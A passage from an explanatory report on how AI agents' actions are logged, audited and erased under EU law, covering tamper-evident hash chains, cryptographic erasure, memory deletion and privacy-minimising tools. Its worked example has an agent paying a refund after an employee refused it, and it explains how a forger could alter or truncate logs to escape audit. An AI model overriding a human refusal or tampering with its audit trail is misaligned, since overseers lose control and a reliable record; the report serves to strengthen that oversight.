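| Time, run number, model version and settings | To monitor the agent and find the right run | At least six months | Technical staff, regulators | Whether Article 12 requires the version |
| Income, rent and debts | To check accuracy and explain the refusal | Until the claim deadline | Loan staff, the applicant, regulators | Whether a merely possible claim justifies this |
| Credit score and agency | To show what the bank relied on | Until the claim deadline | Loan staff, the applicant, regulators | How the bank and the agency share the duty to explain |
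| Remark about the illness | To test whether it affected the refusal | Until the test or dispute ends | A few named reviewers, the applicant | Whether the bank may keep it for this test |
| Exact text sent to the model | To rerun the decision | Six months, longer in a dispute | Reviewers; the applicant for her own data | Whether Article 12 requires the full text |
| Written reasoning | To look for signs of an improper reason | Six months, longer in a dispute | Reviewers; the applicant for statements about her | Whether the bank may offer it as an explanation |
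| Employee's decision and reasons | To show that a person reviewed the case | Until the claim deadline | Managers, regulators; a summary for the applicant | How much review makes a decision human |
| Letter to the applicant | To show what the bank told her | Until the claim deadline | Loan staff, the applicant, regulators | Whether it must mention varying answers |

A data protection authority can demand any personal data and information it needs for its work. The Omnibus also lets bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, request documents created under the AI Act. They ask the national authority that enforces the Act, which can get the documents from the bank. This could help applicants, because one person can't tell from their own refusal whether the agent treats a whole group worse.

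### Recording a deletion without keeping the data

When the bank erases an applicant's data, it needs evidence that it did so, but a detailed record of the request could preserve the facts that the bank was asked to erase. Sun and colleagues report that in 2022 the Belgian authority reprimanded an organisation for storing excessive information about erasure requests in its logs.

They conclude that a log should not contain erased data, should hold only what is essential and should have an expiry date. The bank would usually need to record only a request number, the dates of the request and the deletion, the systems covered and the outcome. It would not need to keep the applicant's letter, which might mention the illness she wants forgotten. But the bank needs some way to match the request number to her if she complains, so even this short record may remain personal data for a while.

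Replacing names is not a safe alternative to deletion. In 2019 the Danish data protection authority penalised a taxi company that had tried to anonymise nine million ride records but kept enough other information to identify the passengers.

As with the refund records, the practical difficulty is finding every copy. Sun and colleagues examined Elasticsearch, a popular search engine for large collections of documents. Its ordinary delete command marks a document as deleted and removes it later, but copies can remain indefinitely in backups and event logs. The researchers wrote a more thorough deletion program and tested it on 36 million documents. The program took about 24 minutes, nearly all of it spent restoring and rebuilding the backup. Clearing the temporary storage slowed the search engine to 50–60% of its normal speed for several seconds.

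A bank could run such a program once a night for all the day's requests. Removing records from tamper-evident logs is harder, because each removal breaks a hash chain. One response is cryptographic erasure, which leaves the encrypted record in place and destroys the key.

### Standards and official guidance

Technical standards are supposed to turn Article 12 into requirements that engineers can implement. Under the AI Act, a system that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. *prEN 18229-1* (2026), from the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, is a draft of such a standard. It has separate sections on events that indicate a risk, events that suggest a substantial modification, and events that help providers and deployers monitor a system, plus one for each of the four items in the biometric list. The structure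 follows Article 12 closely, so the standard's value to the bank will depend on whether the final version specifies log fields for systems outside biometrics.

International standards bodies have been preparing ISO/IEC 24970, a standard on logging by AI systems. *EU AI Act Article 12 takes effect August 2* (2026), an anonymous blog post, reports that no ISO standard on the subject was final in May 2026. This is weak evidence, and the date in the post's title is obsolete because the Omnibus postponed the rules. Even a finished ISO standard would not create the European presumption of compliance unless the EU adopted it for that purpose.

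The Omnibus also provides for Commission guidelines on applying the requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 12 and 26. It sets a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on overlaps with product safety law, but none for those on logging. The Research Institute - Digital Human Rights Center's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), which Austria's social affairs ministry commissioned, already gives businesses some practical help with responding to requests for explanations under Article 86. The manual does not bind regulators or courts.

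A bank designing its log now can start with the biometric list, because it shows the kind of detail lawmakers thought necessary when they were specific. For a loan, the equivalent entries would be the time of the run, the lending rules and outside data the agent used, the input behind the decision, and the person who checked it.

### What the person affected needs from a trace

Developers design most traces to find faults, and a trace that works well for them may be of little use to someone whose application was refused. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public documents about agents. Of these, 46 were research papers, and the rest were mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They recorded which ways of controlling, checking and correcting an agent's actions each document clearly described.

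| What the document clearly described | Documents out of 63 |
|---|---|
| How the agent uses tools | 40 |
| Monitoring or traces | 37 |
| A check placed before a consequential action | 6 |
| A checker independent of the agent | 4 |
| A way to reverse or repair the effects | 2 |
| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 |

Only one document gave a clear way to challenge an action, and it covered the design of AI systems in general rather than a particular agent. Another 28 mentioned a way to do so, such as a feedback form with no promise that anyone would review the complaint, but didn't give enough detail.

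These figures cover only what the documents disclose, and a developer may have a complaints process that it had no reason to mention in a technical paper. One person did the main coding, and the researchers chose documents rich in technical detail and did not interview anyone affected by an agent. The study is therefore better evidence of a gap in what developers publish than of how often people fail to get a remedy. The gap is still large enough to matter to a bank that copies its logging from published designs.

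Shi and DiFranzo argue that different readers need different views of the same record, linked by a common identifier. The bank's engineer might need every model call and error message. The applicant needs to know that an AI system was involved, which of her data it used, what would have changed the result, who is responsible and how to get a review. The European Commission's *Article 26* states that deployers must tell people when they are subject to decisions made with the help of a high-risk system, so the bank will have to give her some of this information without being asked.

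The bank's letter to her should include the run number. If she replies that the agency's score belongs to someone else with the same name, an employee can open the right trace, correct the score and reconsider the loan. Without that number, the bank could be unable to connect her complaint to the decision, even if its record of the decision is complete. The problem is worse for people who never dealt with the bank, such as a former partner whose debts appear in the application, because they may not know that the agent used their data and nobody will have sent them a run number.

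## The Agent Flight Recorder: encrypted records that can be checked and erased

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, September 2026) describes a design that lets an organisation erase an event's contents without breaking the hash chain. The design encrypts the contents of each event and stores a short, readable record of the event separately. An auditor can check these records without reading the contents. The organisation erases the contents by making them unreadable, which leaves the short records unchanged.

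### What the recorder saves

The recorder intercepts each tool call and saves eight fields. For the €80 payment they might hold:

| Field | Refund payment |
|---|---|
| Intent | The model's request to pay €80 |
| Policy check | The rule "refunds need approval", and the result |
| Human approval | The employee's code, the time and the text the employee saw |
| Execution | The exact request sent to the payment service |
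| Effects | The receipt |
| Context | Fingerprints of the order and the returns policy |
| Code | Fingerprints of the program and its payment tool |
| Delegation | Which other agent asked for the payment, if any |

Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the model's written reasoning. They argue that it varies between models and raises privacy concerns, and that the provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. The context field holds the policy's fingerprint, which an auditor can use to confirm that a saved copy is the version the agent read. The auditor can't recover the text from the fingerprint or use it to rerun M3.

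The recorder encrypts these eight fields together. The short record holds the event's number and time, the tool's name, the recorder's identity, a fingerprint of the contents, and a fingerprint of the previous short record.

### Three records in a chain

Changing one letter of a text gives it a completely different fingerprint, or hash. Suppose the employee refuses the refund but the agent pays it anyway. Three of the records might look like this, with invented three-character codes in place of the real ones, which have 64 characters:

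| Record | Event | Fingerprint of previous record | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Employee refuses the refund | 000 (fixed starting value) | 7a1 |
| 2 | Agent pays €80 | 7a1 | c04 |
| 3 | Agent emails the customer | c04 | 5e9 |

If someone later changes "refuses" to "approves" in record 1, its fingerprint becomes e52. Record 2 still contains 7a1, so a program that recalculates the chain finds a mismatch. The forger could write e52 into record 2, but that would change record 2's fingerprint, and record 3 would no longer match.

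Anyone can compute the fingerprints, so a forger who controls the whole log can recompute them through to the end and produce a consistent chain. Only someone who had noted the original last fingerprint, 5e9, could tell that the chain had changed.

Removing the end of the log is easier, because if the forger deletes record 3, records 1 and 2 still match and neither shows that a third record existed. Shaw's crashes accidentally shortened logs in the same way. To detect this, an auditor needs a copy of the log, or at least of its last fingerprint, from somewhere the forger couldn't reach.

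Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) built a simple chain of this kind in Python for *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*. They write that an auditor can recalculate the chain to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log. However, a chain alone can't rule out truncation, because a shortened log passes the same check.

### Publishing a code outside the organisation

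The Flight Recorder regularly puts a fingerprint where the shop can't change it:

1. It groups events into periods of, for example, 100 events. At the end of each period it combines their fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one code is left.
2. It combines that code with the code of the period before.
3. It publishes the result on a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers share and no single party can easily rewrite.

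If Mₜ is the code for the events in period t, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two codes end to end, the published code is:

Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

Each round of pairing halves the number of codes, so the shop can show that one event belongs to a period of 100 events by supplying about seven other codes instead of 99. Removing a whole period leaves a visible gap because the next published code depends on that period.

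The newest events remain exposed until the next publication. At one event a second and 100 events per period, an intruder who took over the computer could delete up to 100 seconds of activity, unless a copy existed elsewhere. The intruder could also record false events from then on, because the chain cannot ensure that what is recorded is true. The shop needs a backup even of older events, because nobody can rebuild a lost log from the 32-byte published code.

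Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that many organisations don't need a blockchain. They think a hash chain and storage that nobody can overwrite are enough for internal audits. Two companies that already trust the same timestamping service can use that instead. The blockchain helps most when the parties to a dispute never agreed on whom to trust. A refund shop could probably email each day's code to its outside accountant.

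### Opening three events out of a thousand

The shop computes its encryption keys in two steps from one master secret:

period key = HKDF(master secret, period number)

event key = HKDF(period key, event number)

HKDF is a standard function that derives new keys from an existing one, and nobody can feasibly recover the original key from the derived keys. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three event keys, which can be used to decrypt those events and check that their contents match the fingerprints in the log. The auditor can't read the other 997 events but can still check their order and that nobody has changed them.

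This protection, called selective disclosure, depends on a cooperative audit. If a court made the shop hand over a period key, the other side could decrypt every event in that period. The order to hand over ChatGPT conversations showed that this risk is realistic.

### What the tests measured

Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a simulated log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two. The table shows the share of tampering attempts that their software detected.

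| Tampering | Hash chain only | With period codes | With published codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping two events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping two versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain alone missed changes to the last event, as in the example with three records. It also can't expose someone who keeps two versions and shows each to different people, because each version is consistent. The perfect scores come from a single run of each test and apply only if the person checking has the period codes or published codes. They don't show that the software can detect an intruder removing all records added since the last publication, and it can't detect an action that never passed through the recorder.

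Recording took a median of 47.6 microseconds per event and 512 bytes of storage. These figures are totals, although the paper presents them as added overhead. Plain logging took 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the recorder added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. About one event in a hundred took far longer, up to roughly 30 milliseconds, because it closed a period and prepared the code for publication. None of the five configurations tested includes encryption, so its overhead is unclear.

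The only real data were 38 events from five runs of a coding agent, and none involved an approval or a request from another agent. The relative overheads followed a similar pattern for these events.

Publishing codes for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing work on a test network and assumed the fees, so the dollar amounts are illustrative.

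Bindschaedler and colleagues also planted failures in simulated runs and searched for the evidence. In one case, a search of the named fields returned exactly the policy check they wanted, while a text search of the plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct. The comparison is weak because any log with well-named fields would beat a text search. The test also can't show how the recorder would perform in a real investigation, since they designed both the failures and the questions.

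### Destroying the right key

With cryptographic erasure, the customer's encrypted message stays in the log and in every backup, but nobody can read it once the shop has destroyed the key. The hash chain still matches because it contains only fingerprints.

Destroying one event key is not enough, because anyone with the period key can recompute it. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore require the shop to destroy or replace the period key. But under their formula, the shop can also recompute the period key from the master secret. Erasure works only if the shop either destroys the master secret too or creates each period key at random.

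Losing a period key also makes all 100 events in the period unreadable, including other customers' refunds. To keep those readable, the shop would first have to decrypt them and encrypt them again under a new key.

*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) uses a method that can remove one key and leave the rest. A single seed produces two seeds, which produce four, which produce eight keys. To forget key 3, the shop keeps the seed for keys 5 to 8, the seed for keys 1 and 2, and key 4. It destroys key 3 and every seed that leads to it. The shop can still compute the other seven keys, but nobody can compute key 3 again.

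### What remains after erasure

The short records survive erasure. They would still show that the refund tool ran at 14:05 and the email tool at 14:06, and the encrypted text would still show roughly how much data each event contained. Anyone who also had the payment service's records could probably work out whose refund it was. At a hospital, the name of a tool alone could reveal what a patient came for.

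A fingerprint can also reveal an event's contents if they are predictable. Someone could guess the contents, compute the fingerprint of that guess and see whether it matched. Guessing correctly would be nearly impossible for a long message but much easier for a yes-or-no decision with a known time. Mixing a secret value into the fingerprint prevents this, provided the shop destroys the secret when it erases the event.

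It is unsettled whether cryptographic erasure satisfies the GDPR. Bindschaedler and colleagues offer it as a practical mechanism and don't claim it is legally sufficient. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which represents the national data protection authorities, addressed related questions in July 2026 in the final version of its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* reports the board's view that deleting a key makes data unintelligible only until someone breaks the encryption. That risk is a good reason to publish only a code and keep the encrypted contents somewhere the shop can delete them.

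The law firm Slaughter and May, in *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, criticises the final text for not giving further guidance on when encryption or hashing amounts to anonymisation. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that the board's general draft on anonymisation treats the same data as personal for one holder and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with them. The leftover times might therefore be anonymous for an outside researcher but still personal data for the shop, which can look up the payment.

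### Memories written from a deleted message

Erasing the customer's message doesn't erase what the agent has written about it. Suppose the shop's agent saves "C-17 was ill in spring" to its memory. A week later it uses that note to write "C-17 needs extra time for health reasons". If the shop deletes only the message, both notes remain.

Ameur and colleagues' software, Linera, makes the key to each memory depend on the keys to everything in the model's input when it wrote the memory. Destroying the message's key therefore makes the first note unreadable, and with it the second, without anyone having to find them. Linera relies on the same links between a memory and its sources that a reviewer would use to trace the false belief about Nvidia back to the headline.

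To test it, Ameur and colleagues hid 71 secrets, such as door codes, in ten long conversations. A small open-weight model wrote memories from the conversations, and they then asked the system to forget the messages containing the secrets. They gave an attacker every file and all the current keys, and counted a secret as recovered if the attacker found either the secret or a surviving memory about its topic.

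| Method | Secrets recovered, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 70 |
| Separate key for each item | 67 |
| Linera | 0 |

Separate keys did little to help erase the secrets because the model had copied 60 of them word for word into its own memories, which had their own keys. Ordinary deletion also left the text in unused parts of database files.

The drawback is that Linera erases too much. It can't tell which message influenced a memory, so it treats every message in the model's input as a source. If each source has probability p of being forgotten, independently of the others, it survives with probability 1 − p. A memory written from f sources survives only if all of them do:

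chance that the memory survives ≈ (1 − p)ᶠ

| Sources behind a memory | Memories left if 1% of sources go | Memories left if 10% go |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 66% |
| 200 | 13% | Almost none |

The measured results were close to this prediction. When the model summarised whole sessions and also read its earlier summaries, each memory had about 180 sources on average, and forgetting 1% of the messages erased 73.0% of the memories. When the model wrote from only four messages at a time, forgetting 1% erased 3.8%.

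The agent can write new memories from the messages that remain. In the tests with whole sessions, forgetting 1% of the messages cut the agent's score for answering questions from 27.8 to 13.8. Rewriting the lost memories took 19 minutes and brought the score back to 27.9. The agent that wrote from four messages started at 31.8 and fell only to 30.7. Short inputs would also help an auditor, who could trace a memory to four possible sources more easily than to 200.

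Erasing fewer memories weakens the protection. When Ameur and colleagues treated only the three most similar items in the input as sources, the topics of 13 secrets remained readable.

They also tested mem0, an open-source program that gives agents a memory, without Linera. They searched for memories about three secrets and deleted every match. Afterwards, no live memory mentioned a secret, but all three secrets were still in mem0's files, partly because its history database keeps the text of deleted memories by design.

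Linera can't help if another message repeats the secret, if someone copied it earlier, or if the model learned it in training. The software also needs access to everything the model reads, so it would miss old memories that a tool fetched by another route. The tests used models with at most seven billion parameters, and more capable models may copy secrets more or less often.

### What an agent reveals when asked

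An attacker may be able to recover a secret by asking the agent, without needing the files. Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) test this in *AfterDeleteBench*. For each invented secret, they prepared two agents. One received the secret, built a summary of its memory, and then lost the original message. The other went through the same steps without receiving the secret. If only the first agent answers correctly, the answer must have come from the earlier message.

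Saleh and colleagues recovered the secret with one direct question in 68% of 200 cases, and in 64% of another 200 with unfamiliar kinds of secret. Agents that had never received the secret revealed nothing. The summary in this test was the original text joined word for word, so it always contained the secret. The results therefore show that deleting a message does not protect the secret if a copy remains, but not how often real agents leave such a copy.

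In a further test, Saleh and colleagues stored the three parts of a code separately, along with a rule for joining them, so that the complete code appeared nowhere. Three models reconstructed it in 62% to 99% of cases. When the third part was missing, no model produced the whole code, but the models often revealed the other two parts. Searching the memory for the complete code would therefore miss parts that the agent could still join.

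The recovery rate fell to zero when the software removed every summary that included the deleted message and rebuilt those summaries from the remaining messages. The test used a perfect record of which messages went into each summary, which a working agent may not have.

A badly designed test can also make deletion look successful. Two models scored zero under one set of instructions, although their replies contained the secret in 77 and 78 of 104 cases. The scoring program looked for the answer in a different part of the reply. A shop testing its own deletions should therefore read some of the replies as well as the score.

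### Three ways to collect or expose less

Encryption limits who can read the personal data but doesn't reduce the amount collected. The shop could also send less data to outside tools, redact its logs, or study only statistics about many runs. Each choice leaves different evidence for a reviewer:

| Question | Less data sent to tools | Redacted log | Statistics only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did an employee approve this refund? | Yes | Yes, if the approval and run number remain | No |
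| What did the outside tool receive? | Yes, the shortened request | Only the parts left | No |
| Did the illness affect the decision? | Testable if the shop keeps M3's input | Testable only if the remark remains | No |
| How common are refunds that mention illness? | Yes, by reading the logs | Only if the remarks remain | Approximately |

In *ToolMinimize*, Li and Xu (2026) describe a person who asks about the weather near their oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital. The agent sends the weather service the hospital's full name and address, although the service needs only the city. On 20 everyday tasks, 81% to 88% of tool calls by three 2024 models included unnecessary personal information. Telling the models to protect privacy lowered this to 36% to 76%.

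Li and Xu's software checks each call before it leaves and removes or shortens what the tool doesn't need. It scores every piece of information it finds:

privacy cost = sum of (sensitivity × exposure × unnecessary)

Sensitivity runs from 1 to 4, and exposure is highest for an outside company with no data contract. The last factor is 1 for unnecessary information and 0 otherwise. In the weather example, the hospital's name scores 4 and the street address and postcode score 3 each, for a total of 10. Replacing them with "New York, NY" reduces the total to 0.

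Across 307 calls by live models, the software reduced measured privacy exposure by 81% to 92%. The true reduction is smaller because the score ignores anything the software fails to find. In its standard form, the software found fewer than half of the direct identifiers, such as phone numbers and email addresses. In a separate test with simulated services, 16 of 20 tasks still gave an equivalent result. The other four did not, because they needed an address for a map and the software had removed it.

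If the refund agent searched the returns policy for "late return because of illness", ToolMinimize might send "late return" instead, so that an outside search service wouldn't learn about the illness. The Flight Recorder would save the original search as the agent's intent and the shortened one as the execution. An auditor could see exactly what left the shop, but the shop's own log would still contain the mention of illness, and the shop would have to protect it.

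Redaction removes details from the log, but software that looks for recognisable patterns can miss a hospital's name that implies a diagnosis. On 60 prepared tasks, Li and Xu found that such a detector reduced their privacy-cost score by 27.6%, while ToolMinimize reduced it by 73.6%. They designed the score, the tasks and one of the competitors, so the exact gap means little, but pattern-based detectors do miss such details. The de-identified ChatGPT logs had the same problem.

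Ojewale and colleagues suggest a compromise: keeping fingerprints and redacted summaries in the main log, with references to full logs that fewer people can open. Most reviewers could then follow the order of events and approvals, and a few could also read the message. This works only while the shop keeps the full logs, and it still has to delete them eventually.

### Clio and Anthropic Insights

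Statistics about many conversations reveal the least about any one of them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes software that Anthropic built to study how people use its Claude models. A model reads each conversation and describes its topic without private details. The software groups similar descriptions and drops groups with too few conversations or accounts. A model then summarizes each group, and another check removes any summary that still contains private information.

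Clio sorted nearly 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics into broad categories with 94% accuracy. It can also find patterns that nobody would notice in a single conversation. For example, it led Anthropic to a network of accounts producing spam for search engines. But Tamkin and colleagues warn that it isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. Similarly, a shop could use such a tool to learn that refund requests often mention illness, but not to learn why its agent made an exception for one customer.

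In 2026 Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let outsiders design studies with it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes projects by groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, each covering about 250,000 conversations. The researchers saw categories and percentages but no conversations. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes mistakes hard to catch, because a badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories and nobody can read the conversations to check.

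Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) says that if researchers ask what Claude did wrong in each conversation and offer no "nothing" option, Claude will name a fault every time. Two analyses of the same conversations also produce different groups. Anthropic therefore warns against using the descriptions to estimate how common a harm is. Similarly, a shop that asked a model for the reason behind every refund would get one even when the record contained none.

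Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the results, and they identified none. But in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) found that private details can still leak when several informal protections are used together, and they dispute that the Imperial audit rules out such leaks.

Anthropic removes some of these protections for its own safety work. Tamkin and colleagues explain that safety analyses skip the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and that a small number of authorised staff can link the results to individual accounts. To act on a particular case, those staff may have to open the original conversation, which they can do only if Anthropic has kept it.
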